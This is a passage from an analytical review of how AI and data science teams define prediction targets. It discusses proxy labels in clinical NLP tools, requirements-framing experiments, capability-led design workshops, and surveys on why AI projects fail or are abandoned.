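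Piggybacking means adopting a formulation that others have used before. The essay-scoring team took its measure of success from the research literature and got a model that almost never gave the top mark of six, because predicting scores from two to five was more accurate overall. Some students submitted dozens of versions of an essay trying to get a six, so the team switched to a measure that gave students some chance of getting one. Refining means making smaller changes to a definition. To decide which animal records should count as a given disease, a data scientist and a veterinarian went through 20 to 30 rounds of finding mistakes and rewriting the rules, and stopped when they had covered the main features of the disease. The data scientist was content to leave about 10% of cases mislabeled.

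Bridging means predicting something easy to measure and then checking it against a better measure. A data scientist at an online learning company wanted to know whether changes to its lessons helped weak readers, but had reading test scores from only a small fraction of schools. They estimated students' reading ability from their behavior in an early lesson, then compared the estimates with the available test scores. Bridging is the only one of the five strategies with a built-in check against a trusted measure of the construct, but only two of the 15 participants described using it.

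One participant gave up on a project altogether. The team was building a model to flag patients in a general clinic who might have celiac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, and the model predicted test results well. But the only patients with test results were those who had already looked ill enough for a doctor to test them, while the clinic would use the model on everyone who came in. The team looked for a workaround, found none that seemed feasible, and stopped. This was the reverse of what happened at CarCorp, because the model was accurate and several groups in the organization supported it. The team stopped because one member with an interest in biostatistics noticed a flaw that the accuracy figures could not reveal. (That person later learned of a statistical method designed for data of this kind, so the project might have been saved.)

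Guerdan and colleagues describe making do as "bricolage," the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for building something from whatever materials are available, and they do not regard it as bad practice. Social scientists learn to define a construct, design a measure and only then collect data, but few data science teams can work in that order. Teams also cannot foresee every difficulty before they have handled the data. Guerdan and colleagues therefore oppose making teams settle the whole formulation before training a model, and compare such a requirement to blindfolding the person doing the work. Limited data had also led to a good idea at the learning company, where the data scientist said that with unlimited data the team would simply have collected test results for everyone.

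Collecting better data can also burden the people a project is supposed to help. The same data scientist would not have recommended testing students more often even if it had been possible, because every test takes time out of a crowded school calendar. So a team that put students' needs first might well choose the proxy.

This defense makes a convincing case for letting teams change a target after the start, but a weaker one for how they decide when a target is good enough. Guerdan and colleagues report "standard erosion" in several projects, in which participants relaxed their standards of validity from one round of changes to the next to gain accuracy or simplicity. They propose that teams set a minimum for each criterion before they begin, which resembles some methods in requirements engineering. Several of the compromises they describe sympathetically also came from projects where a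 mistake would do little harm. The data scientist at the learning company acknowledged this and would have been stricter about a model for university admissions. A model that leads an office to suspend housing payments needs the same strictness.

The researchers found their participants through their professional networks, and many of the most inventive examples came from very experienced people. Less experienced developers may have fewer strategies and check less carefully. The researchers heard only from data scientists, so a project that its developer remembers as a success might look different to the teachers or nurses who had to use the result.

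### Three clinical tools that changed their goals

Published papers record what a team wanted at the outset, what it used as a label, and how it described the result. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) compared these three things for a group of medical tools. They searched two databases for papers from January 2023 to June 2024 on models that use the text of patients' electronic records to support clinical decisions. The search returned 72 results, or 54 without duplicates, and screening left 10 papers that described how a team developed such a model.

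For each paper, the researchers worked out an ideal target from the clinical goal in the introduction, including what the model should predict and who should have assigned the labels. They then compared it with the actual target and found that the two did not fit in three of the ten papers. They read those three papers sentence by sentence and marked every goal the authors mentioned, to see why the work had continued despite the mismatch.

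**Ear, nose and throat referrals.** Abdel-Hafez, Jones and colleagues wanted to help clinicians in Queensland, Australia, sort letters that refer patients to specialists (*Artificial intelligence in medical referrals triage based on Clinical Prioritization Criteria*, 2023). Clinicians put each letter into one of three categories, which call for an appointment within one month, three months or a year. The state has a guideline for this, but clinicians do not always follow it. The goals were to save clinicians' time and give patients fairer access by applying the guideline consistently.

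The team had 17,378 letters from 2019 to 2022, with the categories clinicians had assigned. It knew that many of these categories departed from the guideline, but decided that relabeling all the letters would cost too much. It therefore judged its methods against the old categories, and the best method agreed with them 53.8% of the time, compared with about a third for random sorting. Kernahan and colleagues conclude that the team could no longer show an improvement in the quality of triage and carried on for efficiency, since a tool that copies past decisions can still save time. In the abstract, the team describes a method that automates categorization based on the guideline. Kernahan and colleagues object that this description omits that the tool's categories may not follow the guideline.

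The original paper suggests that the fault was less serious than that. It dates the guideline to 2016, three years before the earliest letters, whereas Kernahan and colleagues describe a model trained on categories that clinicians had assigned before the guideline existed. The best method compared the medical terms in each letter with keywords that clinicians had drawn from the guideline, rather than learning its categories from past decisions. Abdel-Hafez and colleagues used the old categories mainly to choose between methods, and they state that agreement with those categories is not a measure of accuracy.

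The study's own example shows how scoring the tool by its agreement with clinicians could mislead. The guideline places every adult with a lump in the head or neck in the most urgent category. The tool did this for all 101 such letters, while clinicians had put 22 of them in the middle category and two in the least urgent. The tool followed the guideline every time but lost credit for 24 letters because clinicians had disagreed. The team then used the same score to choose its preferred method, so it may have passed over one that followed the guideline more closely. However, clinicians sometimes depart from a guideline for a good reason, such as a patient's other illnesses. The guideline is also a proxy for urgency, so perfect agreement with it would not prove that the sickest patients were being seen first.

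Depression affects up to 20% of people with cancer, and doctors often miss it. In *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data*, de Hond, van Buchem and colleagues (2024) tried to identify patients at risk early, using the records of 16,159 people who began chemotherapy or radiotherapy in a Californian health system. Their label was a depression diagnosis recorded within a month of starting treatment, which only 437 patients (2.7%) had. This figure is not directly comparable with the 20%, because the team excluded anyone diagnosed in the year before treatment and looked only one month ahead. But the label is poorly suited to finding patients whom doctors miss, because if an oncologist overlooks a patient's depression, the model is trained to classify similar patients as not depressed.

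The weakness also makes the test results hard to interpret. At one threshold, the best model flagged 1,417 of the 5,387 patients in the test group, including 98 of the 156 who had a recorded diagnosis. The other 1,319 flagged patients count as false alarms. Some of them may have had the unnoticed depression the model was meant to find, but there is no way to tell from the records.

The team also tried two other labels: an antidepressant prescription, and a referral to a psychiatrist, psychologist or social worker. The model predicted prescriptions about as well as diagnoses, but referrals less well. Neither label solves the problem, since both normally depend on someone noticing that the patient needs help, and doctors also prescribe antidepressants for anxiety. De Hond and colleagues kept the diagnosis because it was the most conservative choice and because earlier research had found it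 matched clinical opinion reasonably well.

Kernahan and colleagues argue that the project could no longer meet its goal of finding patients whom doctors miss. It could still save doctors' time by drawing scattered information together, and applying such a tool to a new group of patients was still of scientific interest. In the discussion section of its paper, the team says it developed a model to identify cancer patients at risk for depression. Kernahan and colleagues criticize this sentence because the model had learned to identify those who get a diagnosis. The abstract is more careful, reporting how many patients "received a depression diagnosis" and calling for future work to refine the label.

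In *Natural Language Processing of Referral Letters for Machine Learning–Based Triaging*, Fudickar, Bantel and colleagues (2024) studied patients with low back pain at a spine center in the Netherlands. The clinical goal was to send each patient to the best of four options: surgery, pain treatment by an anesthesiologist, rehabilitation, or a minimal option such as information and advice. The label was the option that one of four physician assistants had sent the patient to. The team had no record of whether the treatment worked, and acknowledged in the paper's discussion that it could not say whether patients had been sent to the treatment that would help them most.

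Better records would solve only part of this problem. If the center had followed every patient for a year, it would know how a person fared after rehabilitation but not how the same person would have fared after surgery. To learn which treatment is best for which kind of patient, researchers need to compare similar patients who received different treatments, ideally assigned at random.

The project continued because it also had the technical goal of finding out whether information from doctors' referral letters would improve the predictions of a model based on questionnaires. Adding it raised the best model's score from 0.355 to 0.535, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines two kinds of accuracy. Kernahan and colleagues observe that a team can make this comparison with any label, as long as both models use the same label. The unstated assumption is that the improvement would carry over to a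 model with the right label.

That assumption is doubtful here. The two items in the letters most useful for prediction were whether the referring doctor had asked for anesthesiology and whether they had asked for rehabilitation. Fudickar and colleagues conclude that referring doctors influence where the assistants send patients. A model given the doctor's request will therefore predict the assistant's decision better, whether or not the request was good for the patient. The team also extracted what the patients wanted, most often less pain or better functioning, but this did not help predict where they went.

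The abstract concludes that adding information from the letters makes such systems more accurate in "suggesting optimal treatments for individual patients." Kernahan and colleagues consider this inaccurate, since the model predicted referrals. They do not quote the next sentence, where the team says accuracy was too low for clinical use. That important caution does not correct the description of what the model predicts, so a reader could still believe that a more accurate version would recommend the best treatment, when it would only be better at predicting what the assistants do.

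### How a substitute goal keeps a project going

Kernahan and colleagues argue that the teams in these three projects changed their goals because they could not address the clinical problem with their data. None of the teams found that the problem was unreal or unimportant. This differs from the changes designers often make, usually with good reason, when they talk to users or test a prototype and discover that they had misunderstood the problem. Kernahan and colleagues borrow the term "orphaned" for a problem that a project leaves behind because it lacks suitable data.

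The new goals, saving clinicians' time and learning whether referral letters contain useful information, were worthwhile. But a substitute goal may depend on the one it replaced. If clinicians cannot trust an automatic category, they will have to read the letter anyway, and the tool will save little time. Kernahan and colleagues found that the teams did not discuss this possibility, and warn that automating a process without improving it can make its existing faults harder to correct.

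Academic incentives may also explain the change of goals. Researchers can publish a useful comparison of methods whether or not the tool would help a patient, and Kernahan and colleagues acknowledge that this benefits science. A hospital or benefits office building a system for its own use has less reason to be satisfied with such a result, though it may have other reasons to continue a project, such as money already spent or a promise to a minister. None of the three papers presents a tool as ready for clinical use, so they show how a goal can change during development, before any patient is affected.

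Kernahan and colleagues acknowledge that ten papers are also too few to show how common the problem is. Even if the ten were a random sample of such tools, finding the fault in three would be consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 65%. The reviewers found no such fault in the other seven, so using data that happened to be available did not always lead to an obviously unsuitable target. Those seven targets may still have been unsound, because the reviewers had no access to the datasets and relied on what each team disclosed. All three teams they criticized had openly discussed the weakness of their labels, and a team that said less could more easily have escaped notice.

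### What a better target would have cost

The developers in these projects often knew what a better target would be, so the objection that any measurable target would have been just as poor does not fit them well. CarCorp's data scientists asked for dealers' approval decisions. The Queensland team described relabeling its letters to match the guideline, and Fudickar and colleagues suggested following patients to see how their treatments turned out. The obstacle was usually the time or money needed to get the data.

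The effort required varied a great deal, and some teams may have overlooked an easier option. The Queensland team needed correct labels for all 17,378 letters only if it wanted to train a model on them. It could have measured how well a finished tool followed the guideline, to within about five percentage points, by asking specialists to label a random sample of 400 letters. The depression team could have tested its model on a few hundred new patients who had all filled in a standard questionnaire. The back-pain team had no similarly easy option, because it needed to compare the effects of different treatments.

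The car-finance project and the three clinical projects all began with a stated aim, but the available data changed what the developers pursued. This counts against the simple claim that a team avoids the wrong objective by stating the need first. Stating the need did not provide approval records or new labels, and it did not commit anyone to stop if they were unavailable. None of these researchers compared need-first and technology-first teams to see whether technology-first teams stray further.

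The studies suggest that a team can switch from one kind of scoping to the other partway through a project. CarCorp began by asking what dealers wanted, but when the approval records turned out to be missing, it kept its existing data and revised the problem.

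## Experiments on how the wording of a task changes the design

An experiment can estimate how a brief affects a design by randomly assigning different briefs to similar people and comparing the results. Field studies of developers cannot show what the same team would have built from a different brief. Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019) ran such an experiment on the wording of a software specification in *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*. Design researchers have also compared a workshop that started from users' needs with one that started from what AI can do, but with much less control over other differences.

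### "Might" and "shall"

Mohanani and colleagues listed 25 things a health and fitness app could do, based on the features of existing apps. One version of the list called these items ideas and used "might," as in "The system might measure calorie intake." Another version called them requirements and replaced "might" with "shall." Participants had an hour to design the app on paper by sketching its screens and writing explanations.

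The first experiment involved 42 postgraduate students of management and engineering at Lancaster University in Britain. The second involved 34 postgraduates at the University of Oulu in Finland and compared the list of ideas with a list of requirements sorted into five priority levels. All the participants had at least a year of software development experience, but none had worked on health and fitness apps.

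The researchers removed the participants' names, shuffled the designs and gave them to two judges. The judges scored each design from 1 to 5 for originality (how new it was compared with similar apps) and practicality (how straightforward and suitable it was for actual use). A third judge settled disagreements.

| Experiment | Wording of the list | Participants | Mean originality | Mean practicality |
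|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Ideas | 21 | 3.43 | 2.52 |
| Britain | Requirements | 21 | 2.67 | 3.48 |
| Finland | Ideas | 17 | 3.06 | 1.94 |
| Finland | Prioritized requirements | 17 | 2.06 | 3.12 |

In both countries, people who received requirements produced less original but more practical designs. In the British experiment, 12 of the 21 designs based on ideas scored 4 or 5 for originality, compared with one of the 21 based on requirements.

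The researchers measured the size of these differences with Cliff's delta, which compares every requirements design with every ideas design. Delta is the share of pairs in which the requirements design scored higher minus the share in which it scored lower. It is 0 if neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 if one group always does. For originality it was −0.49 in Britain and −0.43 in Finland, and for practicality it was 0.41 and 0.46. These effects are fairly large, but the samples were small and the 95% confidence intervals run from close to zero to about 0.7 in size, so the direction of the effects is better established than their size.

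One of the judges in the British experiment was the lead researcher, who presumably knew what the team expected to find. The differences were similar in Finland, where neither of the main judges was an author of the paper.

### Requirements fixation

Mohanani and colleagues suggest that the cause is "requirements fixation," a tendency to rely heavily on anything labeled a requirement in a specification. A designer with this tendency may fail to question doubtful or conflicting items, treat every item as equally important, or confuse the list with the project's goals.

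Their evidence for this explanation is mixed. After the task, participants rated how important the list had been in guiding their designs. The median rating was 4 out of 5 among people given requirements. Among people given ideas, it was 3 in Britain and 2 in Finland. If fixation made designs less original, people who gave the list more weight should have produced less original work, but that correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. Adjusting for the importance ratings barely changed the correlation between wording and originality, from −0.43 to −0.40. It weakened the correlation between wording and practicality from 0.34 to 0.20, which the researchers had not expected. A single question is also a crude measure of fixation. A simpler explanation for some of the results is that "shall" is an instruction, and someone who follows it may just be doing the job they think they were given.

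Either explanation is a problem for a simple need-first rule that tells a team to write down the need and then build what it describes. Suppose the imaginary benefits office writes, "The system shall detect overpayments." A team that treats this as settled has little reason to ask about underpayments, or whether a reminder would prevent more errors than a detector would catch. The office stated a need before choosing a model, as the rule requires, but stated it so firmly and narrowly that the team may never find a better description of the need.

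The experiments support this worry only indirectly, because the 25 items were app features rather than user needs. "Measure calorie intake", for example, is a solution, perhaps for someone who wants to lose weight. The results are therefore stronger evidence against writing solutions as requirements than against writing down needs. The judges also did not assess whether an app would help anyone, and an original design could easily be worse for its users. In a benefits system, practicality may matter more than novelty, and Mohanani and colleagues say that their findings may not apply to systems constrained by law or government policy.

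They recommend judging each item separately on how much it matters and how much evidence supports it, rather than simply renaming requirements as ideas. They suggest that teams might reserve the word "requirement" for items that score highly on both. A client's insistence does not count as evidence. If a funeral home demands a website in the cartoonish font Comic Sans, that is a requirement in one common use of the word, but it is probably not what the business or the mourners need.

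The benefits office could apply this advice by treating "households receive the amount the law allows" as a requirement and "most errors come from late reports of wages" as a guess to check. The need would still limit what the team could build, but the team could reconsider what causes the errors and how to fix them.

### Matchmaking: starting from a capability

Some designers deliberately start from the technology. Don Norman's essay *Technology First, Needs Last* argues that inventions often don't arise from need, because people who have a tool are good at finding new uses for it. In 1999 Sara Bly and Elizabeth Churchill proposed matchmaking, a method for finding users for a technology. CMU UXA's *Design of AI Products Diving into the Matchmaking Process*, which describes a course at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the method's four steps as technology characteristics, work activities,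 example sites and domain characterization. Students take one technical capability, look for many fields or activities where it might be relevant, and then ask who the customers in each field would be.

This is technology-first scoping, but the matchmaker has committed only to a capability, not yet to a particular use, and can still reject a field where nobody needs the capability. This differs from an office that buys a fraud-scoring product and then looks for something to score.

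Yildirim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Design Resources to Scaffold the Ideation of AI Concepts*, argue that AI projects need some technology-first scoping. Designers who know what users want but not what AI does well tend to propose systems that nobody can build, and they overlook simple uses that would help. To address this, the researchers collected 40 AI features in common use, from spam filters to crop monitoring, and grouped their capabilities under eight verbs, such as "detect," "forecast" and "generate."

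They first tested the collection on ten students of human-computer interaction. Each student designed AI features for one service, such as ride hailing, using a description of its users and their problems. The student then saw slides about the eight capabilities and designed features for a second service. The slides increased the variety of the ideas but made no real difference to their quality, and almost none of the ideas were easy to build. Several students proposed predicting customer cancellations, which are a real problem for drivers and hosts but hard to predict from past bookings. The researchers thought the detailed material about users had encouraged students to think of AI as magic.

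When the researchers reviewed their 40 examples again, they noticed that 25 were useful with only "moderate" performance, which they defined as accuracy below about 90%. For example, a step counter can miss some steps and still show whether its owner walked more today than yesterday. The students had mostly proposed features that would be useful only if they were nearly perfect. The researchers concluded that designers should look for problems where an imperfect model would still help.

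### Two workshops on intensive care

The researchers tried this with a team of 22 (ten health-care professionals, six data scientists and six specialists in design and human-computer interaction). The team wanted to find good uses for its records from 39 intensive care units in 18 hospitals. It held two workshops, each with 15 to 17 members. *Sketching AI Concepts with Capabilities and Examples* (Yildirim, Zlotnikov and colleagues, 2024) describes the same two workshops more fully, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

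In the user-centered workshop, the team started from questions about clinicians' problems, such as how to reduce the paperwork burden, and set aside the limits of technology. The later capability-led workshop opened with slides of everyday AI features, most of them useful even at moderate performance, and the organizers asked clinicians where similar features might help. They also pushed back on ideas that needed near-perfect accuracy. After each workshop, the team agreed on how useful some of the ideas would be and how hard they would be to build.

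The user-centered workshop produced almost no ideas that were easy to build, and only about half of its ideas seemed useful in intensive care. More than a third concerned clinical decisions, where mistakes are dangerous. One idea was to work out how much sedation to give a patient on a ventilator, who may suffer pain and anxiety if given too little and delirium if given too much.

The capability-led workshop produced a wider range of ideas, including some that the team rated as both useful and easy to build. One was to predict which medicines a unit would need so that the pharmacy could prepare them in advance. If the prediction missed a medicine, clinicians would order it as they do now. In a later session, clinicians pointed out that wrong predictions could also waste medicines, and the team considered just telling pharmacists what to expect. A nurse, prompted by the example of a spam filter,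 suggested separating "sick" patients from "busy" ones. An extremely ill patient may need few tasks, while another patient may have wounds that need constant attention. A manager who knew the difference could divide the work better.

The nurse's suggestion is good evidence for starting from a capability. The need was real, but it had not come up in discussions of familiar problems. The example gave the nurse a way to express it that data scientists could use.

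### What the comparison leaves open

The workshops were not a controlled experiment. The same team took part in both, always in the same order, and Yildirim and colleagues acknowledge that members may have done better the second time because of practice. The organizers also ran the workshops differently, encouraging people to ignore technical limits in the user-centered one and challenging unrealistic ideas in the other. If a data scientist had challenged unrealistic ideas in the user-centered workshop, it might have produced more ideas that the team could build.

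The people who generated the ideas also helped rate them. Yildirim and colleagues report that the design researchers considered the capability-led workshop a success, but the data scientists and health-care professionals found it repetitive, and the change in quality was not obvious to them until the lead design researcher presented an analysis. The team could build only a few of the new ideas with the records it had. Ratings of difficulty also go out of date. For example, language models have since made it much easier to write notes automatically from clinicians' conversations, an idea from the user-centered workshop.

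A more basic problem is that the user-centered workshop was not fully need-first. The team asked about users' needs only after it had a dataset and had decided to use AI. Yildirim and colleagues counted it as an improvement that the capability-led workshop produced far fewer ideas that did not involve AI. A need-first team would have no reason to agree, because a checklist or an extra nurse might be the best answer to a clinician's problem. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that a team committed to using AI should learn what AI does well before asking people what they want from it.

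Lists of capabilities may also narrow a team's thinking, much as a list of requirements can. In the capability-led workshop, most of the notes described ideas with verbs like those on the slides. *Define-ML* (2025) similarly reports that design students adopted the language of machine learning when they used another toolkit, whose physical tokens represent types of data and AI capabilities. The intensive care team also kept imagining the classification of patients as an alert or reminder, even though clinicians already receive too many alerts. A feature's popularity does not show that it serves people well. The 40 examples include software that assesses risk in child welfare cases, and the researchers acknowledge that their collection does not record limitations or harms.

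### From an idea to a target

The first two workshops did not settle what a model should predict, so the team took up that question in a third. They used a worksheet that started with what the clinician would see or do, then covered what the model would infer, and then what data it needed. Working through 12 ideas this way exposed a problem with the sedation scores that nurses enter for patients on ventilators. The team had considered using these scores, but clinicians said they did not always match the patient's actual state. Nobody had corrected them, because doctors look at the patient before making a decision. A data scientist working alone could easily have built a model on those scores.

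The team also dropped its original goal of predicting whether a patient could safely come off a ventilator, and decided to predict whether the patient was eligible for the routine tests that come first. In these tests, staff pause sedation and then breathing support. The tests are relatively safe, and a patient who misses them may spend another day on the ventilator. The new target was easier to predict, but it also served a need, since clinicians could explain what happens when a test is missed.

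Even so, one of the team's early sketches was potentially flawed because the system would predict from past data whether a patient *would* receive the tests, not whether the patient *should*. Nurses and respiratory therapists told the team that patients whose eligibility is uncertain often go without the tests, including some who are eligible. A model trained on past practice could learn to predict the same omissions, much as the depression model could learn from diagnoses that doctors had missed. The sketch put the most uncertain cases at the top of the list for staff to review, but that would not help a patient whom the model confidently ruled out. Working with clinicians helped the team find unreliable data, but it did not remove the possibility of a proxy goal.

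### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned teams to technology-first or need-first briefs and then measured how valid their chosen targets were. Researchers could do this with the benefits office's problem, giving every team the same files, time and budget, and allowing every team to pay for new records or recommend against a model. One brief would be to find a valuable use of machine learning for the 20,000 closed reviews. Another would describe households receiving the wrong amounts, and a third would set a sum to recover. All three would need equally firm wording, since Mohanani and colleagues found that firmness alone can change a design. The researchers would keep back a sample of fully checked households and use it to calculate *v*, the correlation between each team's target and the need. If *v* had a standard deviation of 0.2 across teams, 40 teams per brief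 would give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 between two briefs. The researchers would have to count teams that chose a reminder, or no system at all, as a separate outcome. If a need-first brief helps mainly by leading teams to reject a poor target, leaving those teams out could hide that benefit.

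## Why AI projects fail or are dropped: interviews and surveys

Interviews and surveys cover many more projects than the experiments do, and the projects are real. Researchers have asked data scientists, engineers and managers why AI projects fail, who decides what a system must do, and why organizations abandon systems they planned or built. Many respondents mention a badly understood problem, and a few mention a client or colleague who wanted a particular technology from the start.

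Studies of failed AI projects are likely to miss misspecified systems that hit their targets and satisfy their owners. The health-care model predicted cost accurately for health systems across the United States, and before Obermeyer and colleagues published their findings, few people would have thought to name it in an interview about failed projects. Projects can also fail for reasons unrelated to misspecification, such as running out of money.

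### The 80% figure

For *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), the American research institute RAND interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. Journalists often cite the report for the claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail, but RAND did not measure that rate, which would require counting successful projects as well as failed ones. RAND's August 2024 newsletter introduces the figure with "by some estimates," and ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* correctly credits it to research that RAND cited.

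Other outlets dropped the qualification. Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* attributes the number to RAND's own research. RAND wrote that the rate was twice that of IT projects without AI, but the article changed those projects to "non-AI technology-related startups."

The figure means little without a definition of failure. A company that tries five cheap prototypes and keeps the one that works has a failure rate of 80%, and may have spent its money well. The same caution applies to a newer MIT finding that 95% of AI pilots fail, because a pilot is a trial, and some trials should end with a decision to stop. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, reported that the study had pushed down the shares of many technology companies. Neither percentage measures how many AI systems pursue the wrong goal.

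### Misunderstood problems and fashionable technology

RAND's interviewees had each spent at least five years building AI or machine learning models, in industry or in universities. From their accounts, RAND identified five root causes of failure:

- People in the business often misunderstand the problem they want AI to solve, or explain it badly.
- Many organizations lack the data to train an effective model.
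- Some organizations care more about using new technology than about solving real problems.
- Some lack the infrastructure to manage their data and put a model into use.
- Some apply AI to problems that are too hard for it.

Misunderstanding a problem is different from chasing a technology, which is much closer to technology-first scoping. One of RAND's examples is a business leader who asks for an algorithm to set a product's price but needs the price with the greatest profit margin. A model could find the price that sells the most units and still lose the company money. This objective misspecification could easily happen in a need-first project, where the leader starts from a business problem but describes it wrongly.

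RAND's researchers say that misunderstandings about a project's purpose are the most common reason for failure, according to the trade blog article *AI Apocalypse*. They are less clear about how often the pursuit of new technology is to blame. They write that it causes failure "in some cases," but the RAND newsletter reports that they also call chasing the latest models for their own sake "one of the most frequent pathways to failure." Both statements can be true, but neither includes a number, so it is hard to tell how much less common this cause is than misunderstandings about purpose.

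Some projects that chase technology may still have the right goal. The report puts leader-driven and bottom-up failures under separate headings, and *AI Apocalypse* describes engineers who lose focus while chasing "shiny objects." An engineer who insists on an elaborate new model when a simple one would do may waste a year, but the model could still predict the right thing. The objective is at greater risk when the chosen technology also determines what the project is for.

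The interviews may also exaggerate the failings of leaders because, as Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* points out, most interviewees were engineers without management roles. If an engineer says a manager never explained the problem, the manager might say of the same meeting that the engineer never asked about it.

The interviews also did not compare failed projects with successful ones. If six in ten failed projects began with a fashionable technology, but six in ten successful projects did too, the starting point would not help explain why some failed. RAND's list usefully records what experienced engineers think goes wrong, but readers cannot tell from it how much any of the five causes raises the chance of failure.

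RAND recommends that leaders commit each product team to a specific problem for at least a year before starting any AI project. Such a commitment would protect a team from managers who change their minds every few months. But it could also hold the team to a badly stated problem, much as firm wording may have done in the experiments by Mohanani and colleagues.

### Who decides what a system must do

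In *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who build systems with a machine learning component about who is responsible for clearing up misunderstandings about purpose. They sent the survey to partner companies and posted it on social media between January and April 2022. Of the 276 people who responded, 188 in 25 countries completed it.

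The survey divided a project into seven stages and asked respondents how relevant and how complex each one was. They rated the first stage, "problem understanding and requirements", highest on both.

Yet requirements specialists seldom do this work. When asked who handles requirements in their organization, 56% of respondents chose project leads, 55% data scientists, about 30% business analysts and only 11% requirements engineers (they could choose more than one answer). Data scientists, who therefore often handle requirements, tended in the interviews by Guerdan and colleagues to hold a model's predictive performance to a stricter standard than the validity of its target.

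Respondents most often recorded requirements in notebooks, interactive documents where data scientists write and run their code. About 37% had used notebooks, 36% had used user stories (short statements of what a user wants to do and why), and about 17% said their projects did not document requirements at all. Even a clear statement of purpose in a notebook may never reach the people best placed to notice a mistake, such as a caseworker or a claimants' group, because they are unlikely to open it. Without any document, a reviewer would have little to compare the finished system with except its training label.

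Two-thirds of respondents named managing customers' expectations among the hardest parts of defining requirements, and 57% named aligning requirements with data. A team can do the latter by collecting data that fit the need or by narrowing the need to what its existing data can support, as CarCorp did when it had no record of dealers' approvals. The survey had no question about which approach teams usually take. In their own words, respondents also complained of unclear goals, trouble understanding the business, and customers or experts who were unavailable or uninterested.

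These percentages are less precise than the paper reports. Its confidence intervals are about half a percentage point wide, but they seem to describe the average of 1,000 random resamples that Alves and colleagues drew from the answers, and that average becomes more precise with every added resample. For a question that 170 people answered, the usual margin of error is about seven points either way. The difference between project leads and data scientists is therefore too small to rank one above the other, although both are well ahead of requirements engineers.

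The sample is skewed. Most answers came from the researchers' home countries, the largest group of respondents had only one or two years' experience with such systems, and just two people described themselves as requirements engineers. People willing to spend 20 minutes on a survey partly about requirements may also find the subject more important than most of their colleagues do. The survey had no question about whether the finished systems met anyone's need, so it can't show that having a requirements engineer on a project leads to a better target.

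### Systems that organizations drop

*To Build or Not to Build* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) uses "non-development" for a decision not to build a proposed system and "abandonment" for a decision to stop building or using one. Chappidi and Singh reviewed academic papers, journalism and industry reports, and grouped the possible reasons for these decisions into six categories: ethical concerns, feedback from stakeholders, difficulties during development, organizational dynamics, limited resources, and legal concerns. They then looked for these reasons in a public database of AI incidents and in their own survey.

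The database, AIAAIC, held 2,109 entries in October 2025. The researchers searched it for responses such as "suspension" or "withdrawal," removed the cases that did not involve an abandoned AI system, and were left with 91. Organizations had dropped 85% of these systems after deployment and 5% at the proposal stage.

The database relies on public reports, which rarely cover systems that nobody has used. If a benefits office rejects a fraud model in a planning meeting, for example, there is no incident to record. The database is therefore not good evidence that organizations usually notice problems late. Abandoned systems make up only about 4% of the entries, but for the same reason, this figure is a poor measure of how often organizations change their minds.

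Chappidi and Singh recruited practitioners through professional networks to reach less visible projects, and received 28 usable responses. These described 12 abandoned projects and five that continued even though the respondent thought the organization should have stopped them.

The reasons differ between the two sources. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 cases in the database, but to only three of the 17 in the survey. Difficulties during development, such as poor data or a model that did not work well enough, appeared in 14 of the 17 survey cases. Limited resources appeared in four of the database cases and nine of the survey cases. Journalists and campaigners can see that a system discriminates but seldom see its budget. Practitioners know about the budget and the missing data, though they may be less willing to report their own ethical failures.

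Neither set of reasons separates misspecified goals from other causes of failure. A reader of news reports would probably have classed the health-care model as discrimination, which would have been accurate, but the discrimination came from using cost as the label. A developer who reports "poor performance" may have had a bad model or a good model with an impossible target.

One respondent's team planned a system to identify high-risk labor operations but dropped it while still trying to turn the problem into a task for a model. The respondent said that reliable records were hard to get, but that the team could have collected the names of offending vessels from news reports or used a list of illegal fishing as a proxy. Either substitute could have changed the goal, since reporters learn of only some abuses and a ship may fish legally but mistreat its crew. The respondent also mentioned ethical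 concerns, so the lack of a good target may not have been the deciding factor. A count of failed AI projects would include this one, but in terms of objective misspecification it looks more like a success, because stopping kept a doubtful proxy out of use.

On another team, one colleague was "set on" a particular method for using language models. After starting work on the model, the team realized that the method was neither scientifically rigorous nor likely to interest other researchers, and abandoned the project. This resembles technology-first scoping, but it resulted in wasted work rather than a deployed system with the wrong goal.

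The clearest example of a technology-first start in the survey was a project that went ahead. A client wanted a system to extract lease details from documents. The respondent warned that the model might hallucinate details that were not in the lease, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first." The respondent thought the organization should have stopped, but the objection was to the model's reliability. Someone presumably did need the lease details, so the goal was reasonable even if the system might invent a rent figure. The case is good evidence that a client's preference for AI can override a warning, but it is not evidence of a proxy goal.

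Most respondents reported no formal process for deciding whether to build or continue a system, and Chappidi and Singh add that few toolkits for responsible AI include abandonment as an option. Without such a process, a project may continue simply because nobody is responsible for asking whether it should. The labor team's early decision shows that people can stop a project without a formal process, but they need to notice the problem, as the person who warned about the leases did, and have enough influence to act on it.

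Organizations do not always drop a system completely or permanently. Chappidi and Singh excluded many incidents because the developer had only paused or altered the product. The recruitment company HireVue, for example, removed facial analysis from its screening algorithm but kept the rest. Many survey respondents expected their organizations to return to abandoned projects, given "more time" or "better employee bandwidth." These organizations had postponed their plans for lack of time or staff, and had not necessarily changed their view of the problem.

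The survey had only 28 participants, all volunteers, so these proportions can't be generalized to the whole industry. Chappidi and Singh also found that practitioners were more willing to describe projects that continued than ones they had dropped, and organizations tend to keep poor records of abandoned work. The survey is most useful for its individual cases, which show how a project can fail for reasons other than a wrong goal, and how failure can prevent a project from pursuing a wrong goal.

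### One team, two projects

Researchers who watch projects as they happen rely less on participants' memories and on their accounts of who was to blame. Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025) summarizes a study by Arvind Karunakaran, Luca Vendraminelli and Devesh Narayanan, who observed the software developers of a multinational fashion company from October 2019 to December 2023. They followed various AI projects and concentrated on two by the same team, one successful and one unsuccessful.

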